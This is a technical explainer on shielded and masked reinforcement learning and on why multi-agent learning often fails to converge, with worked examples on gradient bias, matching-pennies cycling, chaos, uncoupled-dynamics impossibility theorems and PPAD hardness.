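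Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, often an estimate of the average reward, from the reward to reduce noise. This doesn't change the expected gradient when $x$ comes from the policy, because $e_x-p$ then averages to zero. With the wrong records it averages to $(0.5,0,-0.5)$, so the baseline does change the expected gradient. A baseline of 1.2 changes the update to $(-0.16,0.16,0)$. This happens to correct the sign for $a$, but the learner no longer gets a signal to propose $c$ less often.

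The mistake can also change which policy the learner converges to. If both rewards are lowered by 3, $a$ earns −2 and $b$ earns −1. The correct gradient stays the same, since $b$ is still better by 1. Without a baseline, the gradient computed from the wrongly recorded actions becomes $(-1.06,0.16,0.90)$. Every stored reward is now negative and lowers the probability of the action stored with it, but $c$ is never stored, so its probability rises. If the learner keeps following this average update, it converges to always proposing $c$. The shield then always executes $a$, the worse of the two safe actions.

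With continuous actions, the executed action may not have a usable probability formula, because projection moves whole regions of unsafe proposals onto single points of the safe set's boundary and concentrates probability there. Gros and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid this problem by using the log-probability of the proposed action together with the advantage of the executed one, meaning how much better that action did than the policy's average.

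### Masking has the same trap

A preemptive shield avoids corrections by letting the learner sample only from the safe actions. For a softmax policy, this usually means masking, which replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number. In the example, the probabilities become 0.6 for $a$, 0.4 for $b$ and practically zero for $c$.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that masking still gives a valid policy gradient if the learner computes it from the masked probabilities. With the original rewards of 1 and 2, that gradient is $(-0.24,0.24,0)$. They also tested a "naive" version that samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the example, this gives $(0.18,0.52,-0.70)$. The sign for $a$ is wrong again because the learner treats its data as samples from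 a policy that didn't produce them.

The test was a small real-time strategy game in which an agent harvests resources and many commands are invalid, such as those addressed to a unit that doesn't exist. The agents trained with proximal policy optimization on four map sizes, with four random seeds each. The naive version matched or beat correct masking on three maps and came close on the largest, with an average return of 38.5 against 40. But its policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it needed 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent for correct masking. So training with a biased gradient can still give a good result, but isn't guaranteed to.

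When invalid commands were punished instead of masked, none of the punishments tested brought the average return above 0.5 on the largest map. This comparison probably exaggerates masking's advantage over a post-posed shield, because the game discards an invalid command, whereas a shield replaces an unsafe action with one that may be useful.

Masking leaves the forbidden action's logit unchanged, so agents come to depend on the mask, much as Carr and colleagues' agents depended on their shield. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17.

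### When many proposals lead to one action

Even a learner that stores the right action can lose information. In the three-action example, proposing $a$ and proposing $c$ have identical results, so the learner cannot tell from the reward which to prefer. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

Training on the proposed action instead of the executed one causes the most trouble for deterministic policies, which output a single continuous action. Methods for training these policies use a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each action, and then shift the policy's action in the direction that raises the estimate. Suppose a motor may run at speeds up to 1, its best speed is 0.5, and the policy currently proposes 3. The shield executes 1. It would also execute 1 if the policy proposed 2.9 or 3.1,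 so an accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value and the policy doesn't move. With several action dimensions, the critic's estimate is flat perpendicular to the safe set's boundary, but the policy can still move along the boundary.

A projecting shield creates plateaus, where an algorithm that only follows a local slope can get stuck. The same can happen on a plateau in any MDP, so this is consistent with the argument that a shielded MDP is still an MDP.

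Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of handling the projection. The shield can be part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or it can be the last layer of the policy, so that the learner differentiates through the projection. Gros and colleagues had derived the correction that the second approach needs for deterministic policies, a matrix that removes the directions the safety limits block. But the second approach is not algorithm-agnostic, because the learner has to use the shield's internal calculations.

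In theory, the best achievable return is the same whether the shield is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Even the individual updates are identical for some algorithms with stochastic policies, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions. The updates differ for deterministic policies. If the shield is part of the policy, the projection always removes the perpendicular direction from the gradient. The critic is flat in that direction only to the extent that it is accurate if the shield is part of the environment, and its errors may leave a slope to follow.

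The experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Higher (less negative) returns are better, and the last two columns use the best of several settings.

| Task | Shield in environment | Shield in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with best remedy |
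|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the shield in the environment was clearly better on three tasks, partly because several runs with the shield in the policy didn't converge. The penalty in the fourth column grows with the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which restores a slope on the plateau. Of the two remedies for a shield in the policy, one adds a term to the policy's training objective that pulls each proposal towards its safe replacement, but only as far as the boundary of the safe set. The other trains an extra critic to predict future penalties and can move proposals into the set's interior.

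With the better of these remedies, the shield in the policy performed at least as well as the penalized alternative in the researchers' statistical tests, but it took roughly 4 to 12 times as much computing time. Returns varied widely between runs, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results favours the remedies, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

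### What a punishment changes for one agent

For a single agent with a permissive shield, punishing unsafe proposals doesn't change the best executed behaviour. Take any policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that directly proposes whatever the shield would have executed under $\pi$. A permissive shield passes safe actions unchanged, so both policies lead to the same executed actions and the same ordinary rewards. But $\pi'$ never incurs a punishment. If $J$ is the expected return without punishments and $J_\rho$ the return with them, then

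$$J_\rho(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)=J(\pi')=J_\rho(\pi').$$

The best return with punishments therefore equals the best return without them, however large they are. The punishments only break ties between proposals that lead to the same action. In the softmax example, a punishment of 1 for proposing $c$ changes the correct gradient to $(0.09,0.26,-0.35)$. The learner now moves away from $c$ much faster, and $b$ is still the best action.

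The argument can fail if the shield is not permissive. Suppose a badly designed shield replaces $b$ with $a$ and $c$ with $b$. The agent can then earn 2 only by proposing $c$. If each correction carries a penalty of 1.5, proposing $c$ yields only 0.5, so the agent does better by proposing $a$ and earning 1.

Engineers often want to discourage corrections, because a controller that repeatedly pushes against its limits and is stopped by the shield can start to oscillate (called chattering). Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers for a small quadrotor drone with the shield already in place and a penalty on corrections, and found that the controllers performed better and chattered less. Penalties proportional to the squared size of the correction worked best. They also warn that although an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting, training is not guaranteed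 to reach such a policy.

In the A2C results of Markgraf and colleagues, the effect of a penalty depended heavily on the task. On the pendulum, a moderate penalty raised the average return from −177 to −25 and nearly eliminated corrections. On the navigation task, the largest penalty lowered the return from −19 to −56, and the average number of corrections rose from 57 to 100. One likely reason for the lower return is that an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route requires actions close to unsafe ones. Along that route, random exploration often leads to a penalty even when the learner's intended action is safe, so the learner may get a higher penalized return by staying away. That wouldn't explain the extra corrections, though, which suggest that training failed.

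The proof also depends on there being only one agent, because with several, a punishment can change which joint policies are equilibria.

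## Why does the single-agent proof fail when several agents learn?

The convergence proof for Q-learning requires an environment whose transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. When several agents learn together, each agent's environment includes the others, whose behavior changes as they learn. A fixed shield turns one MDP into another, so the proof still applies to a single learner. With several learners, the shield turns one Markov game into another, and each agent's environment still changes as the others learn.

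### What one agent faces when the others learn

Suppose again that blue is in cell 3 of the shielded corridor and orange is in cell 4. Blue moves left with probability $p$ and otherwise stays. If orange proposes "left" and blue moves away, orange gets to cell 3. If blue stays, the shield holds orange back and orange receives a punishment of −1. From orange's perspective, "left" therefore seems to work with probability $p$ and brings an average punishment of $-(1-p)$. Early in training, blue might move left 20 percent of the time. Once blue has discovered the reward in cell 1, it might do so 90 percent of the time. The average punishment for the same proposal in the same cell then changes from −0.8 to −0.1, although the corridor and the shield have not changed.

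To write this down for any Markov game, let $r^i(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected reward for the joint action $a$, and let $\pi^{-i}_t$ be the other agents' policies after $t$ updates. Averaging over what the others do gives the rules that agent $i$ faces:

$$P^i_t(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}_t(a^{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i}),$$

$$r^i_t(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}_t(a^{-i}\mid s)\,r^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

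In these formulas, the transition function $P$ and agent $i$'s reward function $r^i$ are fixed, but the other agents' policies $\pi^{-i}_t$ can change as they learn. When an update changes how another agent acts in a state, the transition probabilities and expected rewards that agent $i$ faces there generally change too. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The same formulas apply to a shielded game, with $P$ and $r^i$ replaced by their shielded versions.

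If the other agents stopped learning, the subscript would disappear, and agent $i$ would face an ordinary MDP in which Q-learning converges. Training the agents in turns, each until it has found its best policy, would therefore guarantee convergence within each turn, but not across the sequence of turns. In the heads-or-tails game, for example, the two players took turns switching to their best reply, and they cycled.

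### The proof's target moves

The convergence proof tracks the error $\hat Q-Q^*$, where $Q^*$ solves an equation that contains the transition rule and the rewards. Each time the other agents change their behaviour, they change the transition rule and rewards that agent $i$ faces, which gives it a new target $Q^*_t$.

To see what this does, leave randomness aside and suppose that agent $i$ updates its whole table at once using exact averages. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the table before the $k$-th update, measured against the target at that moment, and suppose the target moves by at most $d$ between updates. The update shrinks the error to at most $\gamma e_k$, and then the target moves, so

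$$e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k+d.$$

If the target stays put, $d=0$ and the error shrinks to zero as before. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=0.1$, the bound stops falling at $d/(1-\gamma)=1$.

The bound goes to zero if the target's movements shrink to zero. So the proof would still work if the other agents' policies settled, but proving that they settle would require agent $i$'s policy to settle first. Small step sizes don't remove this circularity, because a greedy agent changes its action completely when one estimate overtakes another, however small the last update was.

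Real Q-learning estimates also contain old data. With step size $1/n$, each entry in orange's table averages everything that has followed that proposal, including rewards received under policies that blue gave up long ago. The shield that switched substitutes in ever longer blocks caused the same problem for a single learner, and here blue can cause it just by learning.

Losing the proof doesn't mean that learning fails. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied two players with two actions each, who both keep adjusting their probabilities in the direction that raises their own expected payoff. Let $r_{jk}$ be the first player's payoff when the first player chooses action $j$ and the second chooses $k$, and let

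$$u=r_{11}+r_{22}-r_{12}-r_{21}.$$

The number $u$ is positive if, on balance, the first player gains from matching the other's choice, and negative if it gains from differing. Let $u'$ be the same number for the second player. With infinitely small steps, the players can cycle only if $u$ and $u'$ have opposite signs, meaning that one gains from matching and the other from differing. Otherwise their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, even though each player's environment changes throughout.

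Players who share one reward have $u=u'$, so they always converge to an equilibrium in this setting, though perhaps to a suboptimal one. Suppose each player receives 2 if both choose action 1, 1 if both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. If each starts out choosing action 1 with probability 0.2, then action 1 has an expected reward of $0.2\cdot 2=0.4$ and action 2 has an expected reward of $0.8\cdot 1=0.8$. Both players therefore shift towards action 2 and end up receiving 1 each instead of 2.

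### Matching pennies, step by step

The heads-or-tails game, usually called matching pennies, has $u=4$ and $u'=-4$, so play can cycle. If the first player shows heads with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and the second with probability $\tfrac12+y$, the coins match with probability $\tfrac12+2xy$. The first player's expected payoff is therefore $4xy$ and the second player's is $-4xy$. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$.

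The first player's payoff rises at rate $4y$ as $x$ increases, and the second player's rises at rate $-4x$ as $y$ increases. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new values are

$$x'=x+4\eta y,\qquad y'=y-4\eta x.$$

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+16\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium unless they start exactly on it. With $\eta=0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4 percent per step. Suppose the first player shows heads 60 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, so their distance from the equilibrium is 0.1. The first player gains nothing by changing its strategy against an even mix, but the second lowers its share of heads to 48 percent. The first player then gains by showing heads less often, and the players' strategies continue to circle the equilibrium as they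 move away from it. After about 82 steps, or a little over two and a half turns around the equilibrium, the distance is 0.5.

At that distance, a player's probability can reach 0 or 1. Cutting an overshooting probability back to 0 or 1 leaves that player exactly 0.5 from an even mix, so the pair can never again be closer than 0.5 to the equilibrium. Their strategies keep cycling near the edges for as long as training lasts.

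A smaller constant step size only delays this growth. With $\eta=0.005$, the same growth takes about 8,050 steps. Shrinking the steps over time can stop it, because the factors $1+16\eta^2$ have a finite product if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. But each step also turns the players round the equilibrium by an angle of about $4\eta$, so if the step sizes add up to infinity, the turning never ends. Q-learning's step sizes have to meet both conditions, and here such step sizes make the players circle the equilibrium forever.

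In continuous time, where each step is infinitely small, the players follow $\dot x=4y$ and $\dot y=-4x$. The squared distance then stays constant, and play moves in a circle. A finite step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle, which causes the growth. If the players take turns and the second responds to the first player's new probability, then $x^2+y^2+4\eta xy$ stays constant. For small steps, play then follows an ellipse as long as it doesn't reach the edges, so it no longer spirals outward but still doesn't settle.

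### Averages can settle when play does not

The time average behaves much better. Since each step changes $x$ by $4\eta y$, adding up $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_T-x_0}{4\eta T}.$$

The numerator stays bounded, so the average shrinks as $T$ grows, at least until play reaches the edges. Over the 82 steps above, the average of $y$ is within 0.04 of zero, while the distance from equilibrium grows fivefold.

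Singh and colleagues prove that in all games with two players and two actions, either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to the payoffs of one. The result holds for infinitely small steps and for finite steps that shrink on a suitable schedule such as $k^{-2/3}$, but it doesn't cover a fixed step size such as 0.05.

How much this helps depends on what the agents will do after training. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policies might end up with a first player that always shows heads, which loses every round to an opponent who shows tails. To benefit from the average, the engineer would have to compute and deploy the average policies instead.

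Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that the circling in matching pennies is typical of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In their model, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture of actions that maximizes the average of these totals minus a penalty, which is usually smaller for more even mixtures. Different penalties produce different standard algorithms, and the players needn't use the same one.

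The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In continuous time, from almost every starting point, play in such a game returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between a player's running totals. The learning rule preserves volume in the space of these differences, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. A second quantity stays constant and keeps the differences bounded. In matching pennies with a quadratic penalty, this quantity amounts to the squared distance from equilibrium, as long as play stays off the edges. By a classical theorem of Poincaré, motion that preserves volume and stays bounded must keep returning.

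If no equilibrium uses all the actions, the agents gradually stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses, and their play cycles among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium in which no agent randomizes.

These players learn well by the usual measure, regret, which is the average amount by which the best fixed choice in hindsight would have beaten them. Their regret falls at least as fast as $1/t$ whatever the other players do. Low regret is enough to prove results about averages, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that regret can be low whether play settles or cycles.

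### From cycles to chaos

With a third action, learning can become unpredictable instead of settling into regular cycles. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player wins an amount $\varepsilon$ from the other whenever they tie. Each player makes an action more frequent in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. This is reinforcement learning in the limit of very small steps. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose all three actions equally often.

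The second player always started with 50 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 25 percent scissors. The first started with 50 percent rock and a varying share of paper. The table shows the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two nearly identical starting points drift apart. A clearly positive value indicates chaos.

| First player's initial share of paper | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
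|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | about 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | about 0 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

At an exponent of 0.049, a tiny difference between two paths doubles about every 14 units of the model's time. Whether play is chaotic depends on the starting point, and regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. Every path earns the equilibrium payoff on average, so a smoothed payoff curve would look the same for all paths.

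To see how common this is outside hand-picked games, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew two-player games at random, with 50 actions per player. Their players chose actions with higher past payoffs more often and gradually forgot old payoffs. Updates used exact expected payoffs, so any irregularity came from the learning, not sampling noise.

Some games settled at a fixed point, some ended in a repeating cycle and others became chaotic. Games were most likely to settle when they were close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and chaos was likely when the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. In the most complex cases, an action could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for long periods and then suddenly be played often.

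Near-zero-sum games settled most easily, even though matching pennies is zero-sum and never settles. The difference is forgetting, which damps the players' oscillations. At a fixed point of this learning rule, an action's probability is proportional to $e^{(\beta/\alpha)v}$, where $v$ is the action's expected payoff, $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting and $\beta$ is how strongly the player responds to payoffs. Even bad actions keep some probability, so the players generally settle near a Nash equilibrium, not exactly on one.

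With more players, they have to forget faster to settle. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players $p$. When payoffs are unrelated and there are very many actions, their approximate calculation gives a stable fixed point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where $e\approx 2.718$. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. In zero-sum games with two players, any forgetting at all is enough for stability, but with three or more it has to exceed a certain rate.

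Simulations with two to five players, using 500 random starting points for each setting, showed the same trend. Computing limits restricted the five-player games to four actions each, and in some of those games the calculation predicted instability but play settled.

When payoffs were positively correlated, so that the players had partly common goals, slow forgetting led to several possible resting points instead of chaos. Adding players made this more common. So a team of robots with a shared reward may be more likely to settle on different outcomes in different training runs than to cycle. The findings for positive correlation come only from simulations, because the calculation doesn't work in that case.

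These results show that cycling and chaos aren't confined to a few contrived games, but random games are a weak guide to how likely either is in a particular task, such as warehouse routing. A random game has a single state, and its payoffs for similar combinations of actions are unrelated, whereas two nearly identical routes through a warehouse usually take about the same time.

### When even the average misses

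*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies games with states and continuous actions. The state is a vector $z$, and each player $i$ applies a control $u_i=-K_iz$, where the matrix $K_i$ is the player's policy. The next state is a linear function of the current state and all the controls, and each player has a quadratic cost function. With a single player, policy gradient is known to converge to the best policy in this setting.

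With several players, the first one faces the system

$$z_{t+1}=\Big(A-\sum_{i\ge2}B_iK_i\Big)z_t+B_1u_1.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B_i$ are fixed, but the other players' policies appear inside the brackets, so the first player's transition rule changes each time another player updates its policy.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that policy gradient can stop only at a Nash equilibrium in these games. However, the equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, which attracts play from some directions and repels it in others. In that case, with probability one, players who start at a random point near the equilibrium do not converge to it, however small their steps.

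To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 1,000 random two-player games for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 percent of the games had an equilibrium of this kind. They then simulated two of these games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away and settled into a repeating cycle. The time averages of their policies didn't converge to the equilibrium either, so the convergence of averages seen in matching pennies doesn't hold for all games.

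Convergence depends heavily on the algorithm and the game. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that play reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum linear quadratic games if the players update in sequence, as leader and follower, and the leader uses a suitable form of gradient.

### What neural networks break

The examples so far use tables, explicit probabilities or small matrices. Most current multi-agent systems use neural networks, which create two further problems.

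For value-based methods such as Q-learning, a network can break the shrinking of errors. In a table, an update changes a single entry. In a network, all estimates share the same weights, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Suppose there is a single weight $w$, and the learner estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and the value of state 2 as $2w$. State 1 leads to state 2, where the episode ends, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. An update in state 1 moves $w$ towards $\gamma\cdot 2w$:

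$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma w-w).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, each such update multiplies $w$ by 1.08 and so makes the error larger. An update in state 2 multiplies $w$ by 0.6, and $w$ grows without limit if state 2 is updated too rarely. A learner that updates both states equally often avoids this, but one that learns from stored or selectively sampled experience may not. A single agent can diverge in this way too. With several agents, the others' policies also influence which states an agent visits, so a mix of updates that is safe at one point in training may not be safe later.

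Policy-gradient agents that use neural networks can stop improving at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Singh and colleagues prove that players whose strategies stop changing have reached an equilibrium, but their proof relies on each player's expected payoff being linear in that player's own probabilities. Linearity means that if any other mixture would be better, a small step towards it already raises the payoff, so a player whose strategy has stopped changing has no better mixture available. The payoff is not linear in a network's weights, so training can settle where every small change to the weights lowers the payoff even though a large change would raise it.

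Learning can also cycle when the players use neural networks. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the results on cycling to a large class of zero-sum games in which the payoff is neither convex nor concave in the players' parameters, as is usual with such networks.

### What partial observation breaks

An agent that sees only part of the state loses the convergence guarantee even if all the other agents stop learning. Suppose orange sees its own cell but not blue. In cell 4, proposing "left" succeeds if blue is far away and fails if blue is in cell 3, but orange has one table entry for both situations. Its estimate therefore depends on how often blue is in cell 3 when orange is in cell 4.

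That frequency changes as blue learns. It also depends on orange's own policy, because blue has more time to leave if orange tends to wait in cell 4. So even if blue's policy were fixed, orange's observations would generally not be the states of an MDP, and the Q-learning theorem wouldn't apply. The learner that couldn't tell how long the tank's valve had been open had the same problem.

If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent with memory can in principle recover an MDP by treating its full history of observations and actions as its state. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With four possible observations per step, there are about a million observation sequences after ten steps, and the theorem requires the agent to try every action after each history infinitely often. In practice, agents compress the history with a neural network, which brings back the problems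 of shared weights.

Shields with memory add to what an agent can't see. When an agent learned alone, giving it its shield's internal state as input was enough. If each agent has its own shield, an agent can still take its own shield's state as input, but its environment can also depend on the internal states of the other shields, because they restrict what the other agents may do. Those states may be hidden from it.

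## Are general guarantees merely unproved, or impossible?

Some general guarantees are impossible. Game theorists and computer scientists have proved that no learning rule in certain large classes always converges. Examples of cycles and chaos are weaker evidence, because they show only that particular rules fail and a better rule might still always converge. The theorems rest on different assumptions about what the agents know, whether they act at random and how much time they have.

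Most of these theorems concern single-state games. They still rule out a guarantee for all Markov games, because a single-state game is a Markov game. They also rule out a guarantee for all shielded games, because a shield that never has to intervene leaves the game unchanged.

### Agents that don't know each other's payoffs

Agents that learn independently know their own rewards and may see what the others do, but they usually don't know what the others are rewarded for. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such learning uncoupled. Let $x^i$ be agent $i$'s probabilities for its actions, $x$ the probabilities of all agents, and $u^i$ agent $i$'s payoff function. A learning rule is uncoupled if

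$$\dot x^i=F^i(x;u^i),$$

so the change in an agent's strategy depends on everybody's current strategies but only on that agent's own payoffs. The rule doesn't have to be sensible in any other way. Agents that are uncoupled stay uncoupled behind a shield, because a shield contains no information about the other agents' rewards.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule of this form converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with exactly one equilibrium. Convergence would be easy if each agent's rule could use everybody's payoffs, because the agent could then locate the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

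One of the two proofs uses a heads-or-tails game for three players, introduced by the economist James Jordan. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a^i$ for showing heads when the next player shows tails, 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and nothing if the two match. If $a^1=a^2=a^3=1$, the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2.

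If $a^3$ rises to 1.1, player 3 is willing to mix only if player 1 shows heads with probability $1.1/2.1$, or about 0.524, so the new equilibrium is $(0.524,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. Player 1's equilibrium strategy has changed although its own payoffs haven't. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1 has the same information at those strategies in the original game, so it also rests there, when it should move back to 0.5. The same argument works for every probability near 0.5 and for the other two players. Near the original equilibrium, therefore, no player corrects its own deviation while the other two are at 0.5.

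The matrix of derivatives $\partial F^i/\partial x^j$ at the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they add up to zero. Stability in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense requires all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which would make their sum negative, so the equilibrium is not stable in that sense.

This argument requires a smooth, deterministic rule that depends only on the current strategies. The theorem holds for any family of games that includes every small change to the payoffs in Jordan's game. Uncoupled rules can still converge to correlated equilibria, where the agents' actions may be coordinated, and to Nash equilibria in special families such as two-player zero-sum games, where an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

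Giving the agents memory helps in individual games but not in all of them. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that for any mixed-strategy equilibrium, some uncoupled rule with additional internal variables is stable there, but every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium that differ in who plays against whom. A learning rule that anticipates where strategies are heading can reach the equilibrium in one game but not the other.

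### Random search succeeds, slowly

Uncoupled agents can do better if they experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that when a game has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, such agents can reach it with probability one while remembering only the last two rounds.

A very simple rule is enough for agents to converge to a pure equilibrium when one exists. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the agents have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, no agent changes its action again. From any other situation they have some chance of reaching that point, so they eventually do.

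It may take a very long time. If there is a single pure equilibrium and each agent has five actions, the chance that two random rounds both hit it is 1 in 625 with two agents and about 1 in 95 trillion with ten.

Other search rules handle equilibria in which agents have to randomize. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes agents that use neither the opponent's payoffs nor its actions, and whose play comes arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium behaviour in any finite two-player game. Germano and Lugosi modified the procedure so that the strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability one in general finite games. Some earlier rules achieved weaker results. Under one by Foster and Young, play stayed near equilibrium most of the time but left the neighbourhood of equilibrium infinitely often.

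No uncoupled rule can avoid the long wait in every game. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for some fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if each agent has only two actions. The bound comes from the information the agents would have to exchange, so faster computers wouldn't help. With 30 agents, each payoff function has $2^{30}$ (about a billion) entries, and a round of play reveals only 30 binary choices.

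### When every agent knows everything

Hart and Mas-Colell's argument would no longer apply if the agents shared their payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption of uncoupledness. They consider all deterministic rules, in continuous or discrete time, under which the next strategies depend continuously and only on the current ones, and agents stay put at every Nash equilibrium.

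They define convergence by a continuous function $V$ that always falls while play is away from equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that for some games, no rule in this class has such a $V$. The example has two players with three actions each, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
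| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Row 1, column 1 is an equilibrium. The row player earns the same from row 3, and switching to it gives another equilibrium. From there the column player can switch to column 2 without lowering its payoff, then the row player to row 2, the column player to column 3, the row player to row 1, and the column player back to column 1. All the mixtures along the way are equilibria too, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

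The proof relies on this loop having a hole while the space of all strategies has none. If a suitable $V$ existed, the learning rule would continuously move the whole space into a narrow tube around the loop while keeping the loop itself fixed. That is impossible for the same reason that a drumskin can't be pushed onto its rim without tearing.

This notion of convergence is strict. Milionis and colleagues discuss a flow on a disc in which every point on the rim is at rest and every point inside moves straight up. All play ends on the rim, yet no $V$ exists, because play leaves from near the bottom of the rim and ends at the top, and $V$ would have to be equal at both. Since nothing holds play in place along the rim, tiny rounding errors could move it from the top back to the bottom, and it would then cross the disc again. So the theorem excludes convergence that is robust to such errors,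 but not every rule under which each undisturbed run ends at an equilibrium.

Games with a loop of equilibria are also rare, since almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge. It computes one equilibrium in advance and moves straight toward it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium. The rule belongs to the class they study, but it hardly counts as learning because the equilibrium is already known.

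They also prove a version for approximate equilibria, where no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. In this version the bad games are no longer rare, because they include every game close enough to the example. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues found numerically that the argument works for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This version needs a stronger assumption, that agents stop at every approximate equilibrium, so it doesn't cover the many learners that would keep improving as long as they could gain anything.

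Neither version applies to rules that involve chance. Even repeatedly switching to a random set of strategies eventually gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although it takes exponential time.

### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Agents that share all their payoffs, remember everything and randomize avoid both impossibility theorems, but they may still need an impractical amount of computing time. The evidence comes from a class of search problems called PPAD. In a typical one, points are linked into one-way lines, where each point has at most one predecessor and one successor. The solver receives the starting point of one line and a short program that computes any point's neighbours. The line must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. With 100-bit names there can be about $10^{30}$ points, so following the line step by step may take impractically long.

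Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for two players and a single state. This means that a fast algorithm for it, one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem. Most researchers doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved this.

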